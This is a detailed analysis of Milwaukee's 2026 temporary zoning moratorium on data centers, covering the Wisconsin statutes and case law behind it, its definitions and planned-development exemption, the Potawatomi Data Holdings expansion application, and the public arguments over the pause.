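If Milwaukee had passed its data center pause as an ordinary ordinance, the pause would have had much the same weakness as Summit's ban. It would have prohibited a use throughout the city, including on land where officials might otherwise have approved a data center as a general office or light manufacturing. Milwaukee could have argued that its pause was temporary while Summit's ban was permanent, but permanence was only one of the features that counted against Summit. The city's lawyers had good reason to avoid the risk, especially since losing could also have meant paying the developer's legal fees.

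In the Summit case, the court relied on a 1999 decision, *Heitman v. City of Mauston*, for the principle that a municipality amends its zoning code when it prohibits a use the code permits, and must follow the procedure for amendments. It took the six features from state Supreme Court decisions of 2012 and 2021. By this reasoning, the vape shop moratorium may have been vulnerable from the day the city imposed it. Wildwood's victory gave future challengers a recent precedent that binds trial courts across Wisconsin, because the Court of Appeals published its opinion. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals' *Court of Appeals Decision* (2026), in another rental dispute, cites it as 2025 WI App 47. Municipal officials soon learned of the ruling from the Wisconsin Towns Association's *Short Term Rentals* (2025), which summarized it for them in August 2025.

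### Two statutes with different purposes

Wisconsin's zoning statute, section 62.23(7), fits Milwaukee's data center pause much better than the state's statute on development moratoria, section 66.1002.

Section 66.1002 began as an attempt to restrain local governments. State law gave them little guidance on moratoria until 2012, according to the Wisconsin Towns Association's *Exploring Local Moratoria in Wisconsin* (2020), slides by Brian Ohm, a planning law specialist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2008 the Court of Appeals upheld a town's moratorium on dividing land into lots, over the objections of the Wisconsin Realtors Association. The Realtors later got the legislature to pass *2011 Wisconsin Act 144*, whose title describes it as "limiting the authority" of cities, villages and towns to enact development moratoria.

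Wisconsin's current statute defines a "development moratorium" as a halt on rezoning land or on approving its division into lots. A city that wants one must first get a written report, either from a registered engineer who finds that a moratorium is justified because public facilities in the city could otherwise run short or become overburdened, or from an engineer or public health professional who finds a significant threat to health or safety. The council must then adopt a resolution on the same grounds. The ordinance must explain the problem, what the city will do about it and how the council chose the length of the moratorium, and it must exempt projects that would have little or no effect on the problem. The city must also hold a public hearing and publish notice at least 30 days ahead. The moratorium can last 12 months, and the council can extend it once by up to six.

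A moratorium under section 66.1002 would have been of little use to Milwaukee. The council can already refuse a project that needs rezoning. Dimitrijevic was worried about projects that need no rezoning and perhaps no hearing, which the section does not cover. The required expert report would also have been hard to obtain. Planners did not expect a large campus in the city, and it is difficult to see how an engineer could have concluded that unspecified smaller projects would overburden public facilities within a year.

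Section 62.23(7) is the state's general law on city zoning. To amend an existing zoning code under paragraph (d), a city must submit the change to its plan commission, publish a "class 2" notice and hold a public hearing. The notice runs once a week for two weeks, the second time at least a week before the hearing. This procedure applies to any change in the uses that a district allows, so a city can use it to stop a project that officials would otherwise have to permit. It does not require an expert report or limit how long the change can last.

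*Municipal Regulation of Data Centers* (2026), a newsletter article for Wisconsin municipalities by the law firm Boardman Clark, also treats a moratorium in the zoning code and a development moratorium under section 66.1002 as separate tools. The firm reported that most of the zoning rules Wisconsin municipalities had adopted for large data centers by spring 2026 were temporary moratoria. It concluded that current state law lets municipalities use zoning to ban data centers outright. If that is right, a one-year ban should be lawful too.

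The firm described two other options, neither of which suited Milwaukee. Interim zoning can freeze land uses for up to two years without a hearing, but only in a municipality that has no zoning ordinance. A licensing ordinance can set conditions on how data centers operate, but if it prohibits data centers, a court is likely to treat it as zoning.

| Route | What it can stop | Main steps | Longest duration |
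|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ordinance, such as licensing | Harmful ways of operating, but not a land use as such | Council vote | No fixed limit |
| Interim zoning, section 62.23(7)(da) | Changes of land use, in places without zoning | Council vote | 2 years |
| Development moratorium, section 66.1002 | Rezoning and land division | Expert report, resolution, 30 days' notice, hearing, council vote | 12 months, plus 6 |
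| Zoning amendment, section 62.23(7)(d) | Any use of land | Plan commission review, two weekly notices, hearing, council vote | No fixed limit |

The city's steps point clearly to section 62.23(7)(d) as the statute behind the pause, although neither the city's agendas nor Urban Milwaukee's reports name it. The pause went to the Zoning Code Technical Committee and the City Plan Commission, and it added a definition to the zoning code. The city planned to publish its legal notices 17 and 10 days before the hearing, on September 11 and 18, which satisfies the rule for a class 2 notice but would have been too late for a development moratorium under section 66.1002. The pause also lets developers request a detailed planned development, a form of rezoning that such a moratorium would stop.

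### Where the six extra months come from

The extension is harder to explain. Fonseca and Jannene both attributed it to state law. Section 66.1002 is the obvious source, because it contains the same combination of 12 months and one six-month extension. Section 62.23(7)(d) doesn't mention an extension and doesn't need to, since a council can amend its zoning code again whenever it follows the procedure.

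The city may have copied the time limits from section 66.1002 as a precaution, so that a judge who thought the statute applied would find the length acceptable. Or Fonseca may have been describing the general law on moratoria without meaning that it governed this one. The difference would matter if the council wanted the extra time, because it could then be asked why it had relied on section 66.1002 for an extension without following the rest of the section. Accounts of the July, September and October proceedings do not mention an engineer's report. The pause also covers data centers of any size, which seems to conflict with the required exemption for projects that have little effect.

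It would be safer to extend the pause through another zoning amendment, with new notices and a new hearing. If the process took as long as it did in 2026, the city would have to start by late July 2027.

A developer could go further and argue that section 66.1002 is the only way for a Wisconsin city to impose a moratorium. The title of the 2011 act gives this some support, since a law meant to limit moratoria would achieve little if cities could avoid it by calling a moratorium a zoning amendment. But the statute's definition is a strong argument against this reading, because the legislature limited the definition to rezoning and land division when it could easily have included building permits or changes to the list of permitted uses. Ohm's 2020 slides list both building permits and zoning amendments other than rezonings as open questions.

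Other local governments have relied on the narrow definition. State law forbids counties from enacting development moratoria, yet Manitowoc County passed a data center moratorium in April 2026. The Green Bay radio station WIXX explained that the prohibition covers only a ban on rezoning or on approving land divisions. This is some evidence of how local officials understand the law, but it would not bind a court.

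Milwaukee looks less vulnerable to two other legal challenges. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that two moratoria near Lake Tahoe, which together blocked nearly all development for 32 months, did not automatically entitle owners to compensation. Milwaukee's pause is much shorter and leaves owners free to use their land for anything else their zoning allows. Wisconsin law also requires the votes of two-thirds of the members-elect for "down zoning", which includes reducing the permitted uses of land, unless the owner agrees. Whether a temporary pause counts as down zoning is debatable, but 13 members of Milwaukee's council voted yes, more than the 10 needed for two-thirds.

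Ohm also advised that a moratorium needs a legitimate planning purpose, such as time to study an issue and write rules, and that a local government has a harder case if it mainly wants to stop an unwanted project. Some of the sponsors' language didn't help the city's case. In a July 27 Urban Milwaukee op-ed, *Why We Support a Temporary Moratorium on New Data Centers*, Dimitrijevic and Alderman Russell Stamper II wrote that every unit of government should do what it can "to slow down this type of development". But the city already had a long draft of permanent rules on file when it passed the moratorium. A judge who gave more weight to conduct than words, as the court did in the Summit case, would find that good evidence of a planning purpose.

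### From a pause to permanent rules and back

Dimitrijevic's first proposal would have started with a pause, as Jannene (2025) reported on December 19 in *Alderwoman Seeks To Regulate Data Centers in Milwaukee*. In the spring of 2026 she wanted to go straight to permanent rules, and in July she said that was what she had originally wanted.

Dimitrijevic introduced the pause on March 3, 2026, to give the city time to write comprehensive standards, according to her press release. The file stayed in the zoning committee for nearly five months while she worked on the permanent rules, which she introduced that spring.

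Permanent rules were attractive because they would make a pause unnecessary. She also told her colleagues that she did not want to "stifle innovation or economic development", and rules on where a data center may go fit that aim better than a halt. A pause also lost its speed advantage once the lawyers concluded that it needed the same notices and hearing as permanent rules.

The permanent rules were hard to write. "The regulation was even a lot harder than I imagined," Dimitrijevic told Urban Milwaukee. The plan commission was due to hold its first public hearing on the rules on June 29. The agenda the city printed on June 18 listed it for 1:45 p.m., 15 minutes before the hearing on the Midtown data center. The city then took the rules off the agenda, according to its list of commission meetings, and gave no reason there or in the minutes. The commissioners therefore spent more than six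 hours on the Midtown proposal without first holding a hearing on the draft rules.

The rules were back on the agenda for July 20, but the City of Milwaukee removed them on July 16 because Dimitrijevic had revised the draft and the City Attorney's Office decided that the changes were substantial enough to require a new public notice. The revision would allow data centers only in Industrial Heavy districts instead of every industrial district, reducing the number of potential sites from about 2,400 to about 600.

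A stricter draft needs a new notice, even though most of the objections had come from people who wanted stricter rules, because a notice also has to warn landowners. The owners of some 1,800 sites could have read the first version, seen that they would keep the option of a data center, and skipped the hearing. In *Oliveira v. City of Milwaukee*, a 2001 case about the city's own zoning, the state Supreme Court explained that a substantial change calls for another notice and hearing because the public must have a chance to comment on what the council will actually vote on. The Court of Appeals quoted this passage in the Summit case.

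The new notice pushed the hearing back by more than two months. Dimitrijevic did not want to bring the rules to the commission during the council's August recess, so the next realistic date was September 28. She thought the draft was "90% there" but expected that the council, the commission or the mayor might ask for more changes. Any substantial change could mean another notice and another delay.

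The pause became useful again because it was much simpler than the permanent rules, so there was less to revise and less risk of having to start over. Dimitrijevic conceded that the two might reach the council at about the same time, making the pause unnecessary, but the permanent rules fell behind.

The delay was risky because a 2013 Wisconsin law, which Ohm described, requires local governments to judge an application by the rules in force on the day they receive it. Long public discussion of stricter rules therefore gives developers a reason to apply before those rules pass. Planners call this a "race of diligence", and preventing it is one of the main purposes of a moratorium.

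Dimitrijevic compared data centers with vape shops, short-term rentals and shared scooters, which Milwaukee had tried to regulate after they spread. This time, she said, she was "trying to get ahead of it".

### Eleven weeks of review

The pause returned to the zoning committee on July 28, four days after her announcement. CBS 58's *Milwaukee Common Council committee postpones vote on proposed data center moratorium* reported that the committee delayed a vote after the City Attorney raised legal concerns, because state law required a public hearing first. The delay was less sudden than this suggests, since Dimitrijevic had already told Urban Milwaukee that she expected no action that day and wanted the meeting to be a first public discussion. "We just can't keep not doing anything for months," she said.

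The agenda also suggests that the committee could not have approved the pause that morning. The City of Milwaukee's *Zoning, Neighborhoods & Development Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026) marks two site-specific zoning changes as public hearings, with instructions for giving testimony, but does not mark the pause, the last of its 17 items, as a hearing. The permanent rules are not on the agenda, although Urban Milwaukee had expected the committee to discuss them as well.

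The pause had also changed by then. The agenda lists it as a substitute ordinance, meaning a new text had replaced an earlier one. Its title covers data centers in general, not just the "large-scale" ones Dimitrijevic had described in March. This broader scope closed the gap that Midtown had exposed.

After July 28 the pause followed the standard route for a change to the zoning code.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Purpose | Result |
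|---|---|---|---|
| August 10 | Zoning Code Technical Committee | Check that the text is lawful, workable and consistent with the rest of the code | Endorsed |
| September 11 and 18 (planned) | Legal notices | Tell owners and residents what would change, and when they can comment | Hearing followed on the planned date |
| September 28 | City Plan Commission hearing | Take public testimony and advise the council | Endorsed |
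| October 6 | Zoning committee | Let a small group of alders review the measure before the full council | Approved unanimously |
| October 13 | Common Council | Enact the ordinance | Approved 13 to 0 |

The moratorium was the only item on the technical committee's August 10 agenda, according to the City of Milwaukee. The plan commission met on August 17, but that was too soon to fit in two weekly notices after the technical review, so the hearing waited until September 28. Supporters and opponents argued over the pause at length at the hearing. From then on, the city kept to every date Dimitrijevic had given in July.

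The pause was not yet in effect during those 11 weeks. Any developer could have filed an application under the old rules after the July announcement, and the pause would probably have come too late to stop it. An ordinary ordinance would have shortened this period considerably, which may be why the council used one for vape shops. No developer is known to have filed during the gap. The risk may have been small, since the city had few suitable sites and the Midtown project had met strong opposition, but the council could not have known that in July.

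### The sponsors, the mayor and the starting date

In July, Stamper, Alex Brower and Robert Bauman cosponsored Dimitrijevic's proposal for the pause. Sharlen Moore, who had criticized the Midtown plan in June, had joined them by the October committee meeting. Peter Burgelis and DiAndre Jackson asked to be added that day, Jannene reported, which would bring the total to seven sponsors on a council of 15. All seven also sponsored the permanent rules, as did Chambers, who had defended the Midtown project and is not among the reported sponsors of the pause.

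Sponsors Bauman, Stamper and Jackson held three of the five seats on the zoning committee, with Bauman as chair and Stamper as vice-chair, so its unanimous vote on October 6 was no surprise. A proposed exemption for the Forest County Potawatomi Community had disappeared from the city's legislative records by then, and the committee did not take it up.

A week later, every council member present, including Chambers, voted for the pause. Dimitrijevic thanked the Legislative Reference Bureau, the council's research staff, and singled out David Gelting, who she said had "made himself an expert on the issue".

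Representatives of the Department of City Development had already indicated that Mayor Johnson supported the pause, and a spokesperson confirmed it on the day of the vote. A veto was therefore unlikely, and 13 votes would have been more than enough to override one.

The exact date the ordinance took effect is not established, and Jannene's report on the vote does not give one. Wisconsin ordinances normally take effect after publication, so the pause probably began some days after October 13. It was evidently in force by the time of the Potawatomi application in November. Unless permanent rules replace it earlier, the pause will expire on October 13, 2027, if the year runs from the vote, or somewhat later if it runs from publication.

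## What the ordinance stops, what it allows, and its first test

Milwaukee's moratorium temporarily bars city departments, boards, commissions, agencies and officers from accepting or processing "virtually any new ..." connected with establishing or developing a data center, according to Jannene's September summary of the ordinance. Developers can still buy land and draw up plans.

The ban on accepting applications matters more than the ban on processing them. An application's filing date determines which rules apply to it, so if Milwaukee had accepted applications during the pause without processing them, developers could have locked in the old code. The ban on accepting them also blocks the usual workaround, because the Board of Zoning Appeals is a city board and so can't take up a request for a data center as a special use.

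The word "new" appears to protect anyone who applied before the ordinance took effect. No such application has come to light.

### Build, enlarge, convert or occupy

The ordinance covers requests to construct, enlarge, expand, convert or occupy a data center. *Milwaukee City Plan Commission approves data center moratorium* (Miston, 2026), a report for the television station FOX6, also described a pause on construction and enlargement.

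The words "convert" and "occupy" may account for most of what the ordinance stops, because Milwaukee has little open land but many empty stores, warehouses and factories. A developer can convert one into a data center with interior work alone. A business also needs an occupancy permit before it starts a new use in an existing building, even if it builds nothing. A pause limited to construction would have let a company move servers into a building that already had enough power and cooling.

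"Expand" is harder to apply. An addition to a building clearly counts, but an operator can also raise capacity inside the same walls by replacing ordinary racks with AI racks that draw more power. That might need only an electrical permit and some new cooling units. City staff would have to decide whether such a job expands the data center or just keeps it up to date, and the reported wording sets no megawatt threshold. A strict reading would stop existing operators from upgrading at all, which nobody on the council seems to have wanted, while a loose one would let a small data center place much greater demands on its neighborhood without a hearing.

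### No minimum size

The pause applies to data centers of any size, unlike Savannah's, which has a threshold of 10 megawatts. Without a threshold, staff do not have to check a developer's estimate of its own power demand, and developers cannot avoid the pause by designing a project to fall just below a cutoff. Dimitrijevic had expected developers to do that with the We Energies tariff.

The drawback is that the ordinance treats a room of rented racks like a campus for training AI models. Alderman Robert Bauman, who cosponsored the pause, complained about this at the October 6 committee meeting. He thought the city had been "roping all data centers into one bucket", Jannene reported. He believed the opposition came from AI facilities on large rural sites, and that some other data centers might do no harm.

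Bauman still voted for the measure in committee. The ordinance allows for his distinction because the council can approve a harmless project through a detailed planned development, but that route suits large companies better than small ones. A company planning a $500 million building can afford three months of plans and hearings, while a business that wants to rent 3,000 square feet for a few dozen racks probably can't and is more likely to wait a year or go to a suburb. The sponsors said they did not want an absolute ban, but the pause comes close to one for the smallest projects.

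### The definition

The ordinance defines a data center as a facility used primarily to run, maintain or give access to computers and network equipment that transmit information (voice, data, text, internet, sound and video). Generators, fuel storage and cooling count as part of the data center, so an existing operator that wanted to add only a yard of generators would have trouble arguing that it was not expanding its data center.

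The list of things transmitted sounds more like telecommunications than AI. Read literally, it would cover a telephone exchange or an internet provider's switching building as well as a hall of servers. A developer is unlikely to succeed in arguing that a facility for training AI models falls outside the definition because it mainly computes and transmits very little. The definition depends on what the equipment does, and a server that nobody could reach over a network would be useless to a paying customer. The words "store" and "process" would have described the industry better, and the city could add them to the permanent rules.

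"Primarily" could also cause trouble, because the reported text sets no percentage of floor area, electricity or revenue at which computing becomes the primary use. This doesn't matter for a building full of servers. But if a building has a laboratory on one floor and rented racks on the next, whether computing is the primary use depends on whether "facility" means the whole building or only the floor with the racks.

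The council's stated reasons for the ordinance are broader than the ordinance's definition. They include demands on energy and water infrastructure and possible effects on the environment and on public health, safety and welfare. The council also wants any data centers to be compatible with Milwaukee's Climate and Equity Plan. A developer who asks for a planned development can expect questions on all of these, although the pause sets no standards for them.

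### Which planned developments are exempt

The ordinance exempts planned developments, as well as server rooms that support another use on the same property. Accounts differ on whether the exemption for planned developments covers only existing ones. In September, Jannene described it as an exception for properties "governed by planned development districts", which suggests land that already has such zoning. Bauman described it the same way in Focal News' *Forest County Potawatomi Plans 25% Data Center Expansion in Milwaukee* (2026), an unsigned local report, saying that the pause does not apply to properties covered by detailed planned developments. But Tanya Fonseca, the city's planning manager, confirmed to the zoning committee on October 6 that a developer could still seek a new detailed planned development for a data center. After the final vote, Jannene again reported that developers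 could do this.

Fonseca's account is more reliable. Her department receives these applications, and she explained the point to the committee a week before the council adopted the ordinance, so members had reason to know what they were voting for. Her account is also supported by the fact that a planned development is an amendment to the zoning code, and a council can't prevent itself from amending its own ordinances. If city staff refused to accept a rezoning application for a data center, a sympathetic alder could introduce the rezoning as legislation.

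The exemption covers both existing planned developments and new ones. An owner whose land already has planned development zoning needs the council to approve an amendment to the approved plans, unless those plans already allow the project. Any other owner needs the council to rezone the land first.

An opponent of a new project could still argue that, read literally, the ordinance requires staff to reject a request to rezone an ordinary lot for a data center. The request is itself an application connected with a data center, and the lot is not yet in a planned development when the request arrives, so it would not qualify if the exemption protects only land that already has the zoning. A judge would probably prefer the planning manager's reading, since the literal one would make the council's exemption nearly useless. But the wording could have been clearer, and no developer has yet made such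 a request during the pause.

### Three proposals under the ordinance

The moratorium does not apply to a server room in a company's own office. For example, an accounting firm can build a room for its own servers in its headquarters, because the room supports the firm's main use of the property. None of the reported wording caps the size of such a room.

The answer could change if the firm rented half of the racks to other businesses, because those racks would support the tenants' work instead of the accounting firm's. The hardest case would be an AI company with 30 desks and a large server hall in the same building. It could present the hall as support for its offices, but anyone comparing the floor area or the electricity bills would conclude the opposite.

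The pause would stop a small computing facility in a vacant store, like the one proposed at Midtown, unless the council approved a planned development. A developer might argue that the Midtown building was primarily for storage, since the 19,000 square feet of computing would have taken up only about 12 percent of the old Walmart. That argument is seriously weakened because the computers would have served outside customers, not the storage units. A property can have several principal uses, as a shopping center does, and the computing facility would have been one of them.

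Calling the facility "computational research" would not help the developer either, because the new definition depends on what the equipment does, which a city inspector can check.

An existing data center may keep operating but may not expand without the necessary zoning approvals, Fonseca told the committee. A new zoning ordinance does not stop a lawful use that existed before it, even if the ordinance would no longer allow that use, Boardman Clark explained to municipal officials. Lawyers call this a legal nonconforming use. Wisconsin's zoning statute protects such a use but not its expansion, and an owner who stops the use for 12 months loses the right to resume it.

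Whether an existing operator can build an addition therefore depends on its zoning. In an ordinary industrial or commercial district, it would have to persuade the council to rezone its land as a planned development. If the land is already a planned development, as Data Holdings' is, the operator can ask for an amendment to the plans.

### When the pause ends

The pause lasts until October 2027 unless the council adopts permanent rules sooner. If it expires without permanent rules or an extension, the city can no longer refuse applications. Staff would have to fit data centers into the older categories again, perhaps as offices or light manufacturing. It is unclear whether the new definition would stay in effect after the pause. If it did, it might make classifying data centers harder, because the code would define the use without assigning it to a district. Developers would then have a good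 reason to apply as soon as the pause ended.

### The Data Holdings application

Less than a month after the vote, a company that had supported the pause made the first known attempt to use the planned-development route. Data Holdings, the colocation business of the Forest County Potawatomi Community, wants to build on the lot next to its data center on West Highland Boulevard. The tribe has applied to the city to amend the detailed planned development for the Wgema Campus, the former home of Concordia University on Milwaukee's west side, Jannene reported on November 9.

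The addition would stand just west of the existing building, on a site now occupied by solar panels. The city approved those panels and a backup battery in 2020, through an earlier amendment to the same planned development, but only for five years while the tribe considered what else to do with the land. Under the new application, the panels would move to the roof. This history supports general manager Ryan Brooks's claim that the expansion fits plans that began several years ago. The tribe would probably have had to return to the city about the lot anyway, since the five years, counted from 2020, ended in 2025.

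The business reason is that the building is nearly full. Brooks told Focal News that only one of its server suites still had space. He said its customers were about 70 private companies and the State of Wisconsin, which uses the site to back up records ranging from park stickers to taxes. According to the application, the purpose is to raise money for the tribal government's services and programs.

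Brooks has distinguished the project from the campuses in Mount Pleasant and Port Washington. "The purpose isn't changing, and this isn't a hyperscale AI development," he told Urban Milwaukee. This is believable because the customers he describes, online stores that must not go down and companies that need backup copies of tax records, are typical of colocation. Colocation customers bring their own equipment, though, and some may want to bring AI servers. The council can't rely on the company's current practices to limit the power density of a new hall, but it can write a limit into the planned development.

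### 59,000 square feet, or 13,000?

The two outlets that reported the project's size disagree. According to Jannene, the application would add 59,000 square feet to the existing 46,000, for a total of about 105,000. Focal News reported that the whole facility would grow from 46,000 to 59,000 square feet, an addition of 13,000.

| | Urban Milwaukee | Focal News |
|---|---|---|
| Existing building | 46,000 sq ft | 46,000 sq ft |
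| Addition | 59,000 sq ft | 13,000 sq ft |
| Total after expansion | about 105,000 sq ft | 59,000 sq ft |
| Growth | 128% | 28% |

Urban Milwaukee's figure is more likely to be right. Jannene attributed it to the application filed with the city and quoted from that document, while Focal News cited no document for its number. The mistake would also have been easy to make, because a reader who saw "46,000" and "59,000" in the same sentence could take them for before-and-after figures.

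Neither number is final. Two days before it published the smaller figure, Focal News reported in *Potawatomi-Backed Data Center Eyes Expansion in Concordia Despite Milwaukee's Moratorium* (2026) that the company had not settled on a size or scope. Brooks also said specific plans were several months away. A 59,000-square-foot addition would fall just under a 60,000-square-foot limit in the draft permanent rules, but Jannene found no evidence showing whether the tribe chose the size for that reason.

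Neither size shows how much electricity the expansion would use. If the new space used as much power per square foot as a typical colocation building, the enlarged facility would draw several megawatts. The computing facility planned for Midtown was about a third the size of the proposed addition, but at 9 to 10 megawatts it could easily have drawn more power than Data Holdings would after expanding.

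### What the existing building shows

Data Holdings has operated in the same neighborhood for 13 years, a record few data center developers can offer a city. Bauman, who represents the area and lives nearby, told the committee that owner-occupied houses stand 20 feet from the building and that "there's never been a complaint". He supports the company, so he is not neutral, but he would also be among the first to hear from an angry neighbor. Urban Milwaukee independently described the facility as having operated without controversy.

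The design probably helps, since the backup generators are indoors, as the city had wanted them to be at Midtown. Brooks said that the site has never lost power and so has never needed the generators. But operators also run their generators regularly to test them, so the neighbors have presumably lived through years of tests. The absence of complaints is therefore better evidence about noise than the absence of outages.

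We Energies must supply nearly all of the building's power, although Brooks described the building as solar powered at the September hearing. He also told Focal News that the company buys power directly from the utility. Solar panels on the ground need about five acres for each megawatt of peak output. The whole property is 2.46 acres, so covering all of it with panels would produce about half a megawatt at noon in summer and nothing at night. A colocation building of this size typically draws a few megawatts at all hours. Putting the panels on the roof instead would not change this much.

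A good record with 46,000 square feet is strong evidence that the operator is competent, but weaker evidence about a building more than twice as large. New cooling units and generators would add noise and might be closer to different houses. The council can check this before it votes by asking for the same engineering reports on sound, water and energy that planners demanded at Midtown. That would be easier here because the operator is known and inspectors can take measurements at the building next door.

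### Why Data Holdings supported the pause

Brooks spoke in favor of the pause at the plan commission's hearing on September 28. He stressed that his company was "not a hyperscaler", according to Jannene. On October 22, nine days after the council's vote, the public radio station WUWM published *This local data center backs Milwaukee's data center moratorium* (Morales, 2026), in which a company spokesperson explained why the company supported the one-year halt. News of the expansion followed on November 9.

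One could easily read this as a business protecting its market. The pause makes it much harder for competitors to open in Milwaukee for a year, just when Data Holdings is running out of space to sell. The zoning on the company's own land lets it apply to add more.

But the evidence for a deliberate strategy is thin. When Focal News asked about the expansion in November, a Data Holdings spokesperson replied that the company was still working out with the city how the pause affected its land. If the company had supported the pause because it was exempt, it would probably have known the answer. Data Holdings also had a less cynical reason to support the measure. Public anger at AI campuses could easily spread to every data center, and supporting rules for the industry is one way for a small operator to show that it is different from those campuses.

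### The exemption that disappeared

In September, the council's file on the pause included a pending amendment, listed under Bauman's name, that would have given the Forest County Potawatomi Community a broader exemption, covering data centers on any tribal land. The amendment was gone from the file by the end of the month.

Losing the amendment probably makes little difference at the Highland Boulevard site. The land already has a detailed planned development, which fixes what the tribe may build there. An exemption from the pause would not have changed those approved plans, so the tribe would still have needed the council to amend them before adding 59,000 square feet. The exemption would have mattered more on other tribal land in the city, where it could have let the tribe build a data center of any size without the hearings that other owners face. It would also have been politically awkward,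 because the council would have been giving one owner a blanket exception while telling residents that it needed time to study data centers.

For the same reason, the application tests the pause less than the headlines suggested. The project would have needed a plan commission hearing, a committee hearing and a council vote even without the pause. The pause has mainly changed the politics, because council members who voted in October to stop data centers from expanding must now decide whether to let one expand. A proposal for an ordinary industrial lot would be a real test of the ordinance, because the city might have granted a permit there before the pause but must now refuse it.

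### City zoning on federal trust land

It is also unclear whether the tribe needs the city's permission at all, because the federal government holds the project's land in trust, meaning the United States has legal title and the tribe has the use and benefit of it. The tribe therefore pays no property tax on the data center site and would pay none on an addition, though it makes a payment to the city in place of taxes in connection with its casino.

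Local zoning generally does not apply to land that the United States holds in trust for a tribe, because a US Department of the Interior regulation, in force since 1965, exempts it from state and local rules on land use or development. The Secretary of the Interior can choose to apply local rules in a particular place, but otherwise a city can't enforce its zoning code against the tribe as it would against a private owner.

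Wisconsin has somewhat more authority on tribal land than most states, because a 1953 federal law known as Public Law 280 gave its courts jurisdiction over crimes and private lawsuits there. A city could argue that this authority includes zoning. In 1976, the US Supreme Court made that argument very difficult when it ruled in *Bryan v. Itasca County*, a Minnesota tax case, that the law did not give states a general power to regulate tribes. A federal appeals court had already ruled in 1975 that a California county could not apply its zoning to trust land. In 2013, the appeals court that covers Wisconsin ruled that the village of Hobart, near Green Bay, could not charge the Oneida tribe stormwater fees on trust land.

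The city's best legal argument would be based on location, because the Wgema Campus is in the middle of Milwaukee, some 200 miles from the tribe's reservation in Forest County and a few steps from private houses. Courts sometimes allow state or local regulation on tribal land when outside interests are unusually strong, and noise from diesel generators can reach neighboring property. But the Supreme Court has treated trust land outside a formal reservation much like reservation land, so distance alone would not give the city control. The city would also have a weak case for an exception if the data center is tribe-owned and has no record of complaints.

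The tribe's consent is a more promising basis for the city's role. A tribe can agree to follow local zoning, and the Potawatomi have acted for years as if they had. Their campus is zoned as a detailed planned development, which the tribe had amended in 2020 and has now applied to amend again. According to Focal News, the city negotiated this zoning with the tribe long ago. If a written agreement makes the zoning binding, the city could rely on a contract as well as its code. Even then, it might not be able to sue, because tribes are immune from most lawsuits unless they or Congress have waived that immunity.

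The tribe has practical reasons to cooperate, whatever a court might decide. The data center depends on city streets, water, sewers and fire protection. Its customers pay for reliability, and they include a state government that would not want its backup site in a legal dispute. The tribe also needs good relations with City Hall for its casino, which gives it much more at stake than one server building does. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the tribe has claimed a right to build without approval. Its reported argument for proceeding despite the pause relies on the city's own planned development zoning.

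Still, the law probably affects how much the council can demand. The council can ask for sound studies or limits on generator testing, and the tribe is likely to agree if the requests are reasonable. If the council refused the expansion outright, it would risk a challenge over whether its approval was required.

### Where the application stands

The Department of City Development has confirmed receiving the application. The tribe must still submit a full set of plans and a written narrative, and the city will make both public before any hearing. The usual review of a planned development follows. Focal News found that the file had already been referred to the zoning committee, which Bauman chairs, but the referral is routine and does not mean a vote is near.

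No hearing dates had been set when Jannene reported on the application, and no report of a hearing had appeared by early December. If the plans arrive in the first months of 2027 and the review takes the usual three months or so, the council would vote in the spring or summer. The pause might still be in force then, or the permanent rules might have replaced it.

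## The arguments for and against a pause

The City Plan Commission spent nearly two hours on the pause on September 28, 2026. The business groups that opposed it also wanted rules for data centers, but they wanted the city to let developers apply while it wrote the rules.

Andrew Davis of the Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce, the region's main business lobby, asked the council in a letter to reject the moratorium and instead "act promptly through its existing public-review process." He wanted clear and enforceable standards that would not hurt the city's growth, jobs or competitiveness, Jannene reported.

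The city had already been trying to do roughly what Davis asked. The permanent rules had missed hearing dates in June and July, and a developer who filed during the delay could have locked in the old code. In the quoted part of his letter, Davis doesn't say how to prevent that. A better argument for his side is that a council that can't stop applications has a strong reason to finish its rules quickly, and the pause removed much of that pressure.

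Some people who disliked data centers made the same case. A Change.org petition, *Ban Large Data Centers and Regulate Smaller Ones in Milwaukee*, argued that the city "doesn't need a freeze — it needs a framework" and urged the council to pass the permanent rules without delay.

### Who gets a say

Dimitrijevic mainly argued that without action there would be "very little public process." That was true only of some sites, since Midtown's special zoning had required a hearing. Residents could not easily have known in advance which kind of site a developer would choose.

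Dimitrijevic and Alderman Russell Stamper II wrote in a July op-ed for Urban Milwaukee that the city must choose "whether residents help write the rules, or simply live with them." They also wanted businesses, unions, utilities and environmental experts to take part. Their districts have some of the highest and some of the lowest property values in Milwaukee.

Their example was Port Washington, where officials had residents removed from public meetings. They also wrote that the community faced litigation over noise, but they may have confused it with Mount Pleasant, where residents sued Microsoft over noise that same month. Port Washington still supports their main point, since its council voted on annexation before anyone knew who would operate the data center.

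A pause gives the city time to involve residents in writing rules, but it doesn't guarantee them a role. When the plan commission endorsed the pause, the draft permanent rules had not yet had a public hearing, so residents had testified at length about whether to stop data centers and much less about what to require of them.

The op-ed also argued that data centers raise greenhouse gas emissions because the power supply still depends heavily on fossil fuels, and that every unit of government should help slow them down. This is a weak reason for a city pause, because a company that builds in a suburb instead will probably buy the same electricity from the same utility and cause about the same emissions.

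The sponsors described the purpose of the pause differently. Dimitrijevic and Stamper wrote that it was "not about opposing artificial intelligence." On the day of the final vote, their cosponsor Alex Brower said that the council was sending "a message to the tech barons" and that "the revolt against AI is happening," according to Jannene.

### Could the city have used special-use review?

Chris Mambu Rasch of Building Advantage, a partnership of construction unions and contractors, proposed an alternative in a letter. He wanted the council to use the special use process, in which the city would examine each project's effects on the power grid, noise and the neighborhood "without shutting the door on high-value, responsible development."

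The city could not have relied on this under the code at the time, because the use tables did not list data centers. Staff would first have had to assign each project to another category. That category and the project's address would then have determined whether it needed approval from the Board of Zoning Appeals, so two buildings with identical equipment could have faced different requirements.

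Madison's code had a closer match for data centers, the "telecommunications centers" category, but the city still found it inadequate. In January 2026, its council paused zoning approvals for new data centers larger than 10,000 square feet, according to the City of Madison.

The Milwaukee council's best alternative to the pause was probably to change the code to do what Mambu Rasch wanted. A short ordinance could have defined data centers and made them a special use in every district where the city was willing to consider them. It would have needed the same notices and hearing as the pause, so it could have reached a final vote at about the same time. Every new data center would then have needed a hearing, but nobody would have had to wait a year.

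The weakness of requiring special permission is that a 2017 state law, Wisconsin Act 67, limits how freely a city can refuse it. The city must grant the permit if the applicant meets, or agrees to meet, the ordinance's requirements and the board's conditions. Those conditions must be reasonable and, as far as practicable, measurable. The city must base its decision on substantial evidence, not personal preference or speculation.

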